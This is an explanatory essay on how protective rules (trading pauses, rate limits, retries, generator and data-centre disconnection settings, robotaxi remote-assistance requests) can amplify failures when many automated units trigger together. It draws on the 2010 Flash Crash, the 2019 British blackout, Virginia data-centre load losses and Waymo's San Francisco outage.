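Staff of the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates US futures markets, reconstructed the crash in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*. Share prices were already falling that afternoon because of worries about Greek government debt. At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts (futures on the S&P 500 index) worth about $4.1 billion. The program aimed to sell at a rate of 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price.

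The program therefore had a rate limit, but the limit loosened as the market got worse. High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought some of the contracts and then traded them back and forth among themselves. This raised the trading volume, so the program sold faster. During one period of about 14 seconds, these traders traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their combined holdings.

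The same company had once taken more than five hours to sell 75,000 contracts, or fewer than 250 a minute. This time it took about 20 minutes, or about 3,750 a minute.

The E-mini price fell more than 5% between 2:41 and 2:45:27, by which time buy orders had shrunk to less than 1% of their level that morning. One second later, the futures exchange automatically paused trading for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price steadied and soon began to rise.

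Five seconds is too short for most people to notice a crash, check the news and decide to buy, so many of the buyers who returned were probably programs. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues found in *The Flash Crash* that on the preceding days high-frequency traders traded in the direction of the price for about five seconds and against it after ten. On 6 May they traded with it for two seconds and against it after four. The pause was slightly longer than four seconds, so it may have given programs time to change direction. But high-frequency traders rarely hold large positions for long, so the recovery must also have needed other buyers.

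The selling program had sold about 35,000 contracts by 2:45. It kept selling, at a faster rate, and sold the remaining 40,000 by about 2:51 while the price was rising. The market could absorb these sales because the buyers had come back.

CME Group, which runs the futures exchange, disputed that the program had caused the crash, partly because the program made most of its sales during the recovery. In 2015 US authorities also accused a London trader of contributing to the crash with deceptive orders. It is also unclear whether the pause ended the fall, since by 2:45 the price may have been low enough to attract buyers anyway.

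### How long a pause has to be

A pause can only bring in buyers who have time to act before it ends. It therefore has to be much longer than the decision cycle of the slowest buyers the market needs, which is the time they take to go from observing to acting.

Wang and Saxena put the reaction time of high-frequency trading at less than 0.0001 seconds, compared with more than 240 seconds for the language-model design TradingAgents. If traders make their decisions at evenly spread times, the share who can act during a pause is simply the length of the pause divided by the length of their cycle, up to 100%:

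| Buyer's decision cycle | 5-second pause | 2-minute pause | 5-minute pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| 240 seconds | 2% | 50% | 100% |
| 30 minutes, such as a fund manager who needs approval | 0.3% | 7% | 17% |

Of 400 agents with a 240-second cycle, only about eight would reach a decision during a pause like the one in 2010. AI agents may be much faster than people but still too slow for a pause designed around high-frequency traders. A simpler agent that makes a single call to a language model would need less time.

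The right length for a pause also depends on what buyers need to find out. FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash* reports that a joint advisory committee to the SEC and CFTC thought the five-second pause had worked well on 6 May but could be too short after major news. A program can check within milliseconds whether a price is still falling, but to find out whether a bank has failed, it may have to wait for a statement from the bank.

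The futures exchange now has longer pauses too. CME Group's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes a two-minute pause if S&P 500 futures move more than 3.5% within an hour outside US trading hours. A longer pause can be worse, because it gives sellers more reason to rush to sell before it starts and leaves linked markets without a price for longer.

### Halts that other traders did not share

The New York Stock Exchange had its own safeguard in 2010. When a share's price moved too fast, the exchange stopped matching orders automatically and temporarily switched to an auction, as WatersTechnology's *NYSE Retiring LRP Ahead of Limit Measures* explains. Traders called this "slow mode". It was meant to give buyers time to arrive, but other exchanges kept trading the same shares at full speed.

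A sell order that could not trade immediately in New York could therefore go to an exchange with hardly any buyers. Some sell orders that afternoon reached one-cent bids that market-makers had posted only to meet a formal duty to quote a price. SEC chair Mary Schapiro blamed differences between exchanges' rules for worsening the disruption, according to Euromoney's *FX comment* on the regulators' preliminary report.

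The New York exchange thought its slow mode was useful and objected to retiring it. The slow mode may have both helped trading in New York and sent some orders to worse markets. It can't explain most of the damage, because most of the securities with cancelled trades were exchange-traded funds, and their main listing exchange had no slow mode.

The final SEC and CFTC staff report put more weight on pauses that trading firms set for themselves. Many firms' systems stopped automatically when prices moved too far, so that staff could check the data and decide how much risk to take. Each firm had good reason to pause, but together the pauses removed many of the buyers. According to *Heterogenous criticality in high frequency finance*, some high-frequency firms kept trading, and the high volume helped large sell orders go through faster.

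One problem with limits on individual AI agents is that a frozen agent can't buy either. In Wang and Saxena's simulation, freezing the agents worked well partly because the value traders had no limits. If the rule had frozen them too, nobody would have been left to buy the outside seller's shares.

Regulators responded by making markets halt together. CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010) reports that in June 2010 the SEC approved single-stock halts that applied across all US markets. Index futures now also stop when the whole stock market halts, and they resume in coordination with it, according to CME Group's *S&P 500 Price Limits*.

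Markets that pause together can restart at different times. A newer safeguard at the futures exchange, Velocity Logic, pauses a future whose price moves too far too fast. CQG's *Introduction to the CME Globex Velocity Logic* (2023) describes a version in which the related options also pause, then resume a few seconds after the future does. This lets options traders see the new futures price before options trading resumes.

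### Why a rate limit makes an agent late

A limit on a single agent can also go wrong because of timing. When agents react to each other within seconds, a rate limit, unlike a size limit, can delay an agent's response.

In the invented market, an agent that would otherwise sell 15 shares sells 13 if its size limit is 13, and it sells nothing once the price stops falling. The limit makes the response smaller but does not delay it.

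Now suppose an agent calculates how many shares it should own and trades towards that target. Its target swings smoothly between 4,000 and 6,000 shares every ten minutes, but a rate limit allows it to trade only 200 shares a minute. Once the pattern has settled, its holding looks like this:

| Seconds since the target's peak | Target | Actual holding | What the agent does next |
|---|---|---|---|
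| 0 | 6,000 | 5,167 | Keeps buying |
| 100 | 5,500 | 5,500 | Starts selling |
| 200 | 4,500 | 5,167 | Keeps selling |
| 300 | 4,000 | 4,833 | Keeps selling |
| 400 | 4,500 | 4,500 | Starts buying |
| 500 | 5,500 | 4,833 | Keeps buying |

The target starts to rise again after 300 seconds, but the agent still owns more shares than the target, so it keeps selling for another 100 seconds. This delay is a sixth of the ten-minute cycle, or 60 degrees. For a third of each cycle, the agent is buying while its target falls or selling while the target rises.

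Marino and Sodja (2026), in *Nonlinear effects of actuator rate and acceleration limits on closed-loop systems*, derive the general formula for machines with parts that can only move so fast:

lag = arccos(πR / 2ωA)

Here A is how far the target swings to either side of its midpoint, R is the rate limit, and ω (omega) is the angular frequency, 2π divided by the length of the cycle. In the example, A is 1,000 shares, R is 200 shares a minute and ω is 2π/10 per minute, so the fraction is 0.5. The angle whose cosine is 0.5 is 60 degrees.

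The formula follows from the table. In half a cycle, the agent can trade 5 × 200 = 1,000 shares, so its holding can swing only 500 shares to either side of 5,000. The holding stops rising and starts to fall when the falling target meets it at 5,500. The target is then 500 shares above its midpoint, half of the 1,000 shares it swings to either side.

This holds only if the limit affects the agent throughout the cycle, which requires R/(ωA) to be below about 0.537, or a limit below 337 shares a minute here. The target never changes by more than about 628 shares a minute, so a limit above that would have no effect. Between those two values, the limit affects only part of each cycle.

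| Rate limit, in shares a minute | Lag | Swing in the holding, either side of 5,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 628 or more | None | 1,000 |
| 300 | 69 seconds | 750 |
| 200 | 100 seconds | 500 |
| 100 | 126 seconds | 250 |
| 50 | 138 seconds | 125 |

A tighter limit delays the agent's trades more but also makes them smaller, so a very tight limit may do little harm. The lag never exceeds a quarter of the cycle, which is 150 seconds here.

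The operator may also see no lag when testing the limit. If the target swings by only 300 shares either way in a quiet week, it never changes by more than 188 shares a minute, so a limit of 200 causes no lag. The lag appears only when the swings get larger or faster, which is when other traders are most likely to be in trouble too.

Whether the lag matters depends on the agent's goal. If it has to sell a fixed number of shares, its target doesn't change while it waits, and selling more slowly gives buyers time to arrive. In the simulation by Paulin and colleagues, longer gaps between orders made a flash crash less likely at every order-size limit they studied. This is consistent with Wang and Saxena's finding that faster AI traders deepened a crash.

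The lag does more harm when an agent normally steadies the market by buying low and selling high. Its target is lowest when the price peaks. With a lag of 100 seconds, it is still selling 100 seconds after the price has begun to fall, so it adds to the fall it would normally resist. If thousands of such agents have the same rate limit, they may all lag at the same time.

### The same lag in aircraft

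This problem also occurs in fighter aircraft, because the surfaces that steer them can turn only so fast. If a pilot moves the stick faster than the surfaces can follow, the aircraft responds late. The pilot may then overcorrect, which requires even faster movements and makes the lag worse. Engineers call the result a pilot-induced oscillation.

In August 1993 a Swedish JAS 39 Gripen fighter crashed during a display over Stockholm after its pilot made large, rapid stick movements. The control surfaces reached their rate limits, and the pilot lost control and ejected. Nobody was killed. Marino and Sodja link this kind of oscillation to Gripen accidents and to the crash of an American YF-22 prototype.

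Rundqwist and Ståhl-Gunnarsson (1996), engineers at the Gripen's manufacturer, Saab, write that the flight control system typically has a phase margin of 45 degrees, which is roughly how much extra lag it can take before its corrections start to reinforce the oscillation. The trading agent's lag of 60 degrees would exceed that margin. But its rate limit also halves the swing, which weakens the feedback, so the comparison doesn't prove that a market of such agents would be unstable.

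Some of the rate limits were safeguards that the designers had put in the software to stop the hydraulic machinery from reaching its own limits. When these software limits took effect, they added a lag that could destabilise the aircraft.

*A Brief Study of Conditionally Enabled Phase Compensated Rate Limiters* (2008) describes the onset of these oscillations as "cliff-like", so a pilot may get little warning. It proposes a limiter that compensates for the lag and can stay inactive in normal flight. Saab's engineers also developed a way to compensate for the lag.

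A trading agent could similarly change direction as soon as its target does, without first catching up to it. In the example, its holding could still swing by 500 shares either way, but in time with the target. But its holding would often differ from its target, and the gap could become large after a series of uneven swings.

Nobody appears to have tested this kind of lag in a market of AI agents. An aircraft has one pilot and well-understood physics, while agents in a market change one another's targets, and those targets rarely swing in a regular pattern. The formula can help spot a rate limit that might cause trouble, but it can't predict a crash.

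### Whether to keep or discard blocked orders

A rate limit also needs a rule for orders that exceed it. The agent above compares its current holding with its current target before each trade, so it keeps no queue. A simpler system might queue blocked orders and carry them out in turn.

Suppose the target begins to fall from 6,000 shares and the agent sends a sell order for every share of the decline. After five minutes it has ordered 2,000 sales but completed only about 950. The target then rises, but the new buy orders wait behind the remaining sell orders. The agent keeps selling for about five more minutes, by which time its target is back at 6,000. The delay grows with every cycle because orders arrive faster than the limit lets them through.

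| Treatment of blocked orders | How long the agent keeps selling after its target starts to rise |
|---|---|
| Keep them in a queue | More than 5 minutes the first time, then longer |
| Discard them and compare the holding with the target again | 100 seconds, once the pattern settles |
| Discard them and never make them up | Not at all, but the holding no longer matches the target |

Queues are therefore dangerous for orders that depend on a changing signal. Outside markets, an agent might request extra servers during a surge in customers and receive them only after the surge has ended. Queues are better suited to orders that will still be needed later, such as this month's salary payments, but the agent should still be able to cancel them.

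Discarding orders can also do harm, because some may be buy orders. *Rock around the Clock* (Jacob Leal, Napoletano and colleagues, 2014) simulates a market in which slow traders act at regular intervals and fast traders act when the price moves. It defines a flash crash as a fall of at least 5% followed by a recovery within 30 minutes. No flash crashes occurred with slow traders alone, but with fast traders about nine occurred in every 1,200 one-minute sessions, lasting 14 minutes on average.

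When the fast traders' unfilled orders expired sooner, flash crashes became more frequent but shorter. Recovery was faster partly because old orders no longer stayed in the market, much as deleting piled-up sell orders sped up recovery in Mizuta and Yagi's simulation. But in this model, buy orders disappeared too, which may be one reason crashes became more common.

When Velocity Logic pauses options, the exchange cancels market-makers' mass quotes (single messages that set prices for many options at once) and rejects new ones. These quotes are the most likely to be out of date after a sudden move. Traders can still enter, change or cancel individual orders, so they can prepare for the restart. Databento's *Market Halts, Volatility Interrupts, and Price Bands* (2025) describes the paused state as "Pre-Open", the name for the period when traders normally prepare for the start of trading.

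### Batch auctions

An exchange could also slow all trading slightly at all times, so that it depends less on emergency pauses. In *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (2015), Budish, Cramton and Shim propose replacing continuous trading with frequent batch auctions. The exchange would collect orders for a short interval, such as a tenth of a second or a full second, and then match them at one price. Unfilled orders could stay for the next auction.

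Their target was the race for speed. The E-mini and the S&P 500 fund SPY should move together, but for a few milliseconds one price can be out of date, and the fastest trader can profit from the difference. Between 2005 and 2011, these opportunities went from typically lasting 97 milliseconds to 7, but the profit from each one hardly changed. Traders were spending more and more on speed to compete for the same money.

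With a batch auction every second, being 0.1 milliseconds faster than another trader helps only when news arrives in the last 0.1 milliseconds before the auction, which happens one time in 10,000. Otherwise, both orders arrive in time and the traders have to compete on price.

Batches do not stop a panic by themselves. In the invented market, the 400 agents' orders are already matched in one batch per round, and the falls still grow. Like a pause, longer rounds would help only if they brought in more buyers. Suppose every round draws 1,800 buy orders instead of 900, while the agents still react once per round. After the opening fall of 5%, the next falls would be 4.2%, 3.2%, 2.1% and 0.7%, and the panic would end without a cap.

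A one-second batch is too short to do this for a buyer with a four-minute decision cycle. Batches of several minutes might work, but they would turn trading into a series of pauses, and anyone who needed to trade quickly would have to wait even on calm days.

Batches also have the same problem as the New York exchange's slow mode. If one exchange uses them while others trade continuously, traders waiting for the auction can see prices move elsewhere, and some will take their orders there. A trader who wants to buy one share and sell another at once also can't be sure of either price until the auctions end.

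Taiwan's stock exchange matched orders in batches for many years before switching to continuous trading in March 2020. It was still using batches when Hsieh, Kim and Yang found that share prices tended to keep moving towards their daily limits. Batch auctions therefore did not prevent that pattern, although the study can't show whether continuous trading would have made it stronger.

### Compulsory delays

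A compulsory delay, or speed bump, holds each order for a fixed time before it reaches the market. The US exchange IEX sends incoming orders through a long coil of fibre-optic cable, which delays them by 350 microseconds. This gives the exchange time to update certain orders before faster traders can take advantage of an old price. The delay is far too short for new buyers to arrive during a panic.

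A delay long enough for that purpose would create its own lag. If the trading agent's orders all arrived 100 seconds late, the agent would lag as much as it did under the rate limit of 200 shares a minute, but its holding would still swing by the full 1,000 shares in either direction. For an agent whose target keeps changing, a long compulsory delay can therefore be worse than a rate limit that causes the same lag.

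When prices fall without rebounding, a delay could still help by slowing each round of selling. It would also give a monitoring program time to cancel a faulty order before it takes effect, which works best if cancellations aren't delayed too.

Some exchanges have proposed delaying only orders that would trade immediately, so that market-makers can update or cancel their quotes first. Supporters argue that market-makers will offer better prices with this protection. In 2020 the SEC rejected a proposal from the exchange Cboe EDGA to delay such orders by up to four milliseconds. The protection would be least desirable in a crash, because buyers could use it to withdraw their bids just before a wave of sell orders arrived.

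## Systems where stopping or waiting does harm

A five-minute pause in share trading does most people little harm. An investor who wanted to sell 100 shares at noon still owns them at 12:05. Existing orders can stay in the exchange's order book, and trading restarts with an auction that sets one price for everybody. Some investors lose by waiting, such as those who must raise cash by a deadline, but nothing is damaged while trading is paused.

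Other systems lack one or more of these features. A web server's customers resend their requests if they get no answer. Power stations have to generate electricity at the moment someone uses it. A car that stops in a junction blocks other traffic. In such systems, a rule that makes one unit stop or wait can spread the problem it was meant to contain.

### Requests that come back

Programs that call other programs over a network usually retry when a request fails. This is sensible because most failures have a temporary cause, such as a lost message. But retrying is dangerous when an overloaded server caused the failure.

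Huang, Magnusson and colleagues (2022), in *Metastable Failures in the Wild*, illustrate this with a server that can handle 1,000 requests a second:

| Stage | Capacity per second | Requests per second |
|---|---|---|
| Normal operation | 1,000 | 700 |
| Another task takes up part of the machine | 600 | 700 |
| Replies arrive late, so clients send their requests again | 600 | 1,400 |
| The other task ends | 1,000 | 1,400 |

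The original problem is gone by the last stage, but the server is still overloaded. Its replies are late, so the clients keep retrying, and the server spends its time on requests whose senders have stopped waiting. *Formal Analysis of Metastable Failures in Software Systems* (2025) points out that the server's useful work can stay near zero long after the original problem has disappeared.

Engineers call this a metastable failure. *Metastable Failures in Distributed Systems* (Bronson, Charapko and colleagues, 2021) identified the pattern from a decade of running very large systems and found that the root cause is often a feature that normally makes the system more efficient or reliable.

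The loop resembles a panic in which the signal is delay instead of price. If every late request leads to one retry, the server in the example recovers only when new requests drop below 500 a second. With three retries per late request, they would have to drop below 250. The server can handle 700 a second as long as nothing disturbs it, so the operator can't tell from its normal performance that it might not recover from a disturbance.

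*The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) reports that Huang and colleagues studied 22 metastable failures at 11 organisations and found that retries kept the overload going in more than half of them. At least 4 of 15 major outages at Amazon's cloud service in a decade were metastable. The study relied on public incident reports, so it covers large, well-documented failures better than small ones.

One common remedy is random backoff. After each failure, a client waits longer before it tries again, for example one second, then two, then four. If 1,000 clients failed together and used these exact waits, they would all retry together every time, so each client picks a random moment within its waiting period. Spreading 1,000 retries over ten seconds reduces the spike to about 100 requests a second.

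Backoff postpones retries but doesn't cancel them. If 700 new requests arrive every second and each fails once and is retried, the server will eventually receive 700 retries a second as well, however long the clients wait. The delay helps only if the server catches up in the meantime. A server that can handle 1,000 requests a second and receives 700 new ones can clear a backlog of 3,000 in ten seconds, provided no retries arrive before then.

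A cap on retries reduces the total number of requests. If clients can retry no more than one request in ten, the server receives at most 770 requests a second and recovers, but some requests fail permanently.

In the software pattern called a circuit breaker, a client's program counts failed calls to a service. After too many, it stops sending them and reports a failure immediately. After a set time it sends a test request, and if that succeeds, it resumes normal traffic. The pause gives an overloaded server time to recover. But if thousands of clients use the same threshold and 30-second wait, they may all stop and then resume at the same time, which could overload the server again.

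AI agents may add more load than ordinary programs because they can look for another way to reach their goal. Suppose an agent's request to a hotel-booking service fails. The agent might retry it, prompt a language model for a new plan, search for other hotels and request prices from five of them. That makes eight more requests, most of them to services that were working normally.

Retries can also multiply between layers of software, even when each layer has a modest limit. If the agent makes three attempts, the booking tool makes three for each of those, and the network software underneath makes three for each of the tool's attempts, the server may receive 27 requests for one room.

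The incidents in the 2022 study happened before such agents were common, so the agents' effect on real outages can still only be inferred. A service could reduce the risk by replying that it is overloaded and giving each agent a different time to retry, but this works only if the agents obey.

### Generators with the same settings

An electricity grid can't pause and hold demand for later the way a stock exchange can hold orders. The frequency of the alternating current falls when demand exceeds generation and rises when generation exceeds demand. Operators try to keep it close to 50 hertz (Hz) in Britain and 60 Hz in the US. If it moves too far from that level, equipment disconnects to prevent damage.

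On 9 August 2019, lightning struck a transmission line north of London at 4:52 p.m. Such strikes are common, and the line's protection cleared the fault within a tenth of a second. But several generators failed or disconnected almost immediately, and more followed. The table uses figures from Ofgem's *9 August 2019 power outage report* (2020), the British energy regulator's investigation:

| Event, in order | Generation lost |
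|---|---|
| Small generators react to the voltage disturbance | About 150 MW |
| The Hornsea 1 wind farm becomes unstable and cuts its output | 737 MW |
| A steam turbine at the Little Barford power station shuts down | 244 MW |
| Frequency falls faster than 0.125 Hz a second, and more small generators disconnect | 350–430 MW |
| About a minute after the strike, a gas turbine at Little Barford shuts down | 210 MW |
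| Frequency reaches 49 Hz, and more generation disappears, probably from small generators | About 200 MW |

The system operator had enough reserve power to cover a loss of 1,000 MW. When the frequency dropped below 48.8 Hz, local networks automatically cut off 1.15 million customers to save the rest of the grid.

The small generators were set to shut down when the frequency changed too fast, since that usually means a generator has lost its connection to the main grid. If a fault cuts off part of a local network, a generator that keeps running there can be a safety hazard. On 9 August, however, the frequency was changing that fast nationwide, so generators that were still connected shut down too, and each shutdown made the frequency fall further.

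These disconnections may have turned a near miss into a blackout. The reserves had stopped the first fall in frequency at 49.1 Hz, after a loss of roughly 1,500 MW. If the rate of change had not triggered the small generators to disconnect, the total loss after the first gas turbine failed would have been only about 1,340 MW. The frequency might then have stayed above 48.8 Hz, although Ofgem did not model this.

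Cutting off customers also worked less well than planned. The local networks disconnected 892 MW of demand, but demand on the national grid fell by only 350 MW, apparently because small generators supplying about 550 MW disconnected at the same time. E3C's *GB power system disruption on 9 August 2019* (2020), a review by government and industry, could not establish whether cutting off customers had caused the generators to disconnect.

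The frequency was back at 50 Hz within five minutes of the strike, and all customers had power within 45 minutes. Rail delays lasted until Sunday, two days later. Safety systems had shut down 29 trains when the frequency fell below 49 Hz, and 22 units then stayed locked out until a technician could reset them. Ofgem concluded that the trains would not have caused this disruption if they had reset automatically once the frequency recovered.

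Restarting too early can also be harmful. Two local network companies reconnected customers before the system operator told them to, and Ofgem found that this could have jeopardised the recovery. If enough demand returns before there is generation to meet it, the frequency falls again.

Britain had already begun to change the settings. Since 2014, its rules had required generators above 5 MW to tolerate faster changes in frequency, and they had complied by 2018. A programme for smaller generators started in 2019, too late to prevent the blackout.

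### Data centres that leave the grid

In Virginia, the problem was the opposite: customers disconnected themselves. At about 7 p.m. on 10 July 2024, a device that protects a transmission line from lightning failed and caused a permanent fault. Automatic equipment switched the line back on several times in case the fault had cleared. It had not, so the voltage dipped six times in 82 seconds. About 1,500 MW of data-centre demand left the grid, according to NERC's *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions*. (NERC, the North American Electric Reliability Corporation, sets reliability standards for the grid.)

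The data centres have batteries and generators to keep their computers running if the grid fails. Many also count voltage dips, and typically switch to their own power after three dips within a minute, staying on it until someone reconnects them by hand. When the third dip came, 16 seconds after the first, about 1,260 MW of demand dropped off the grid at once and stayed off for hours.

Two reasonable precautions had combined badly. The line's equipment kept trying to reconnect it, and the data centres' counters recorded each attempt as a new disturbance. The data centres kept their power, but the grid suddenly had too much generation. Frequency and voltage rose, though not to dangerous levels, and NERC warned that larger losses of demand might be harder to manage.

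A larger loss came on 22 July 2026, when an equipment failure took another line in Virginia out of service. According to PJM, the regional grid operator, 2,970 MW of data-centre demand disconnected first. The loss of that demand raised the voltage, which caused another 1,099 MW to disconnect. The net loss was about 3,800 MW, more than twice that of 2024.

This was a panic in the strict sense, because the first group's precaution worsened the signal that made the second group act. The second wave was 37% as large as the first, a loop gain of about 0.37, so the chain soon ended. PJM restored the balance within nine minutes. The loop gain could be higher if more data centres with similar settings connect to the same part of the grid.

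The usual remedy is a ride-through rule, which requires equipment to stay connected during brief disturbances. Unlike most limits, which force a unit to stop, this rule forbids stopping too early. Someone has to impose it, because each data centre's operator would rather switch to its own power than risk an interruption, and most of the harm from switching falls on the grid.

Data centres can stay connected to the grid during a voltage drop without endangering their computers. In some designs, batteries supply the power for a fraction of a second, and the load returns to the grid as soon as the voltage recovers. Most of the trouble in 2024 came from data centres that stayed disconnected after the voltage had returned to normal.

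Regulators are now making this a legal requirement. Texas approved ride-through rules for data centres in July 2026 (DiGangi, 2026, *Texas PUC approves ‘ride-through’ rules for data centers*). On 16 July, six days before the Virginia event, the federal energy regulator ordered NERC to submit a first set of mandatory standards by the end of the year. The proposed standards would apply to computing sites of 50 MW or more with high-voltage connections (Walton, 2026, *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption*). NERC and PJM sent separate proposals to the federal regulator in November (Patel, 2026, *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*). PJM does not expect the minimum ride-through requirements themselves until 2027.

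### Driverless cars waiting for an answer

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and knocked out many traffic lights. Waymo's driverless cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send a request to a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to go. This safeguard adds only a short wait when a single car uses it, but that evening many cars sent requests at the same time.

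The company had about 70 remote assistants, according to The Voice of San Francisco. Suppose all of them were on duty and each confirmation took 30 seconds. They could answer 140 cars a minute. If ten cars asked in the same minute, all would get immediate attention, but if 800 asked, the last would wait almost six minutes at its junction. All the figures except the number of assistants are invented to show how a wait can grow from seconds to minutes even when no car has a fault.

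Waymo wrote in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), published within days, that its cars had crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals that day. It acknowledged a "concentrated spike" in confirmation requests and a backlog that "in some cases" delayed responses and added to congestion. The post did not give the number of cars that had stopped.

The number became public in January, after the company first claimed it was confidential. In a filing to California's Public Utilities Commission, Waymo (2026) reported 1,593 stops of at least two minutes in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. They involved at most 829 cars, so some cars stopped more than once. The city's transport authority, SFCTA, wrote of more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, apparently confusing stops with cars.

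Even the correct figure is hard to interpret. Waymo noted that it includes stops for ordinary traffic and other causes, and that over 96% ended when the car drove on by itself. But at a public hearing in March, the company declined to say how long its disabled cars had obstructed traffic. City officials reported that Waymo's cars had delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation. Neither of the company's accounts includes these incidents.

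The timing is also in dispute. Waymo's filing describes no notable problems until about 5 p.m., when requests rose far above their usual level, and Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 p.m. The head of the city's emergency department told the hearing that problems with driverless cars had begun "almost immediately". Her staff called Waymo's hotline for emergency crews 31 times, and one call was on hold for 53 minutes.

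The company and the city agree on the main point, that requests arrived faster than people could answer them. Philip Koopman, an expert on driverless cars quoted by Fortune (2025), called this an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. This seems right, since each car did what its designers intended. The company had set a rule for a single uncertain car, but the whole fleet shared the people who answered requests.

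Waymo now alerts staff when requests about dark signals rise suddenly across its fleet, and it can mark a whole region as having a power cut. Cars there then don't need to ask remote workers about the signals, as a Waymo manager explained in ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026). This removes the queue of requests, but also a human check when junctions are unusually chaotic. Whether the change makes the streets safer depends on how often the remote workers used to correct the cars, which Waymo has not disclosed.

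A fix for dark traffic lights does not address other causes that can stop many cars at once. In July 2026, San Francisco's mayor asked for statewide standards after Fourth of July gridlock involving Waymo cars, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026). In November, Waymo paused its service in the city after several cars got stuck on flooded streets and caused traffic jams, according to Campbell's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026).

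California has also tightened its rules. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) announced that companies must answer calls from emergency crews within 30 seconds and direct their cars to leave an emergency zone within two minutes of an official order. The second rule treats stopping on the spot as a hazard.

For a car, stopping safely means getting out of traffic first. Some software agents also need a safe way to stop. If an operator freezes an agent after it has cancelled a patient's old appointment but before it has booked the new one, the patient has no appointment. A better kill switch would give the agent a short time to finish or undo the task it had started, and then block anything new. Letting it continue would be unwise if it were faulty or under an attacker's control, so an operator would still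 need a way to stop it instantly.

### Varied thresholds and staggered restarts

The generators, the data centres and the cars all followed settings that made sense for a single unit. The harm came when hundreds of units reached the same setting at the same time. Changing the setting for every unit only moves the point at which they act together, so giving units different settings can help.

The timings of the dips in Virginia show what this might have achieved. A data centre with a threshold of three disconnected at the third dip, and one with a threshold of four would have disconnected about five seconds later. One with a threshold of five would have stayed connected throughout, because no one-minute period contained more than four dips. If a third of the 1,260 MW had used each threshold, the grid would have lost 420 MW of load, then another 420 MW, and the other 420 MW would have stayed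 connected.

Britain's emergency scheme for cutting off customers already works in stages. E3C describes nine, each triggered at a lower frequency than the last, and only the first took effect in 2019. It disconnected about 5% of demand, and the frequency was back above 48.8 Hz within 200 milliseconds, so the other stages were unnecessary. Disconnecting the customers in all nine stages at 48.8 Hz would have blacked out far more people for no benefit.

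Stages work well there because the frequency responds almost immediately. With a slower signal, later stages may begin before the first has taken effect. Varied thresholds also can't help if the signal passes all of them, as it would in a deep enough crash. Thresholds are unlikely to vary on their own, because many operators keep the manufacturer's default. Someone has to assign different ones, and preferably rotate them, since the units with the most sensitive settings will be interrupted most often.

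Restarts need the same care. NERC recommends that grid operators agree with large customers on how fast they may reconnect. At 50 MW a minute, 1,500 MW of data centres would take half an hour to return, which would give power stations time to increase their output. Waymo similarly brought its parked cars back to their depots in waves.

A staggered restart could also help after a freeze on trading agents. Suppose, as in the earlier simulation with AI traders, that 400 agents hold 300 shares each and a steady sale lowers the price by $1 for every 80 shares sold per second. When a freeze ends, all of the agents are still set to sell. If they do so within their normal four-minute cycle, they sell 500 shares a second and the price falls by about $6.25. If the operator releases them at random moments over 20 minutes, they sell 100 a second and the price falls by about $1.25.

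In a market, however, the first agents to restart would sell at better prices than the last, and traders outside the scheme could sell before those still waiting. An exchange's reopening auction avoids this by giving everyone the same price at the same moment. Data centres have no such reason to compete to go first, so a grid operator can release them in turn.
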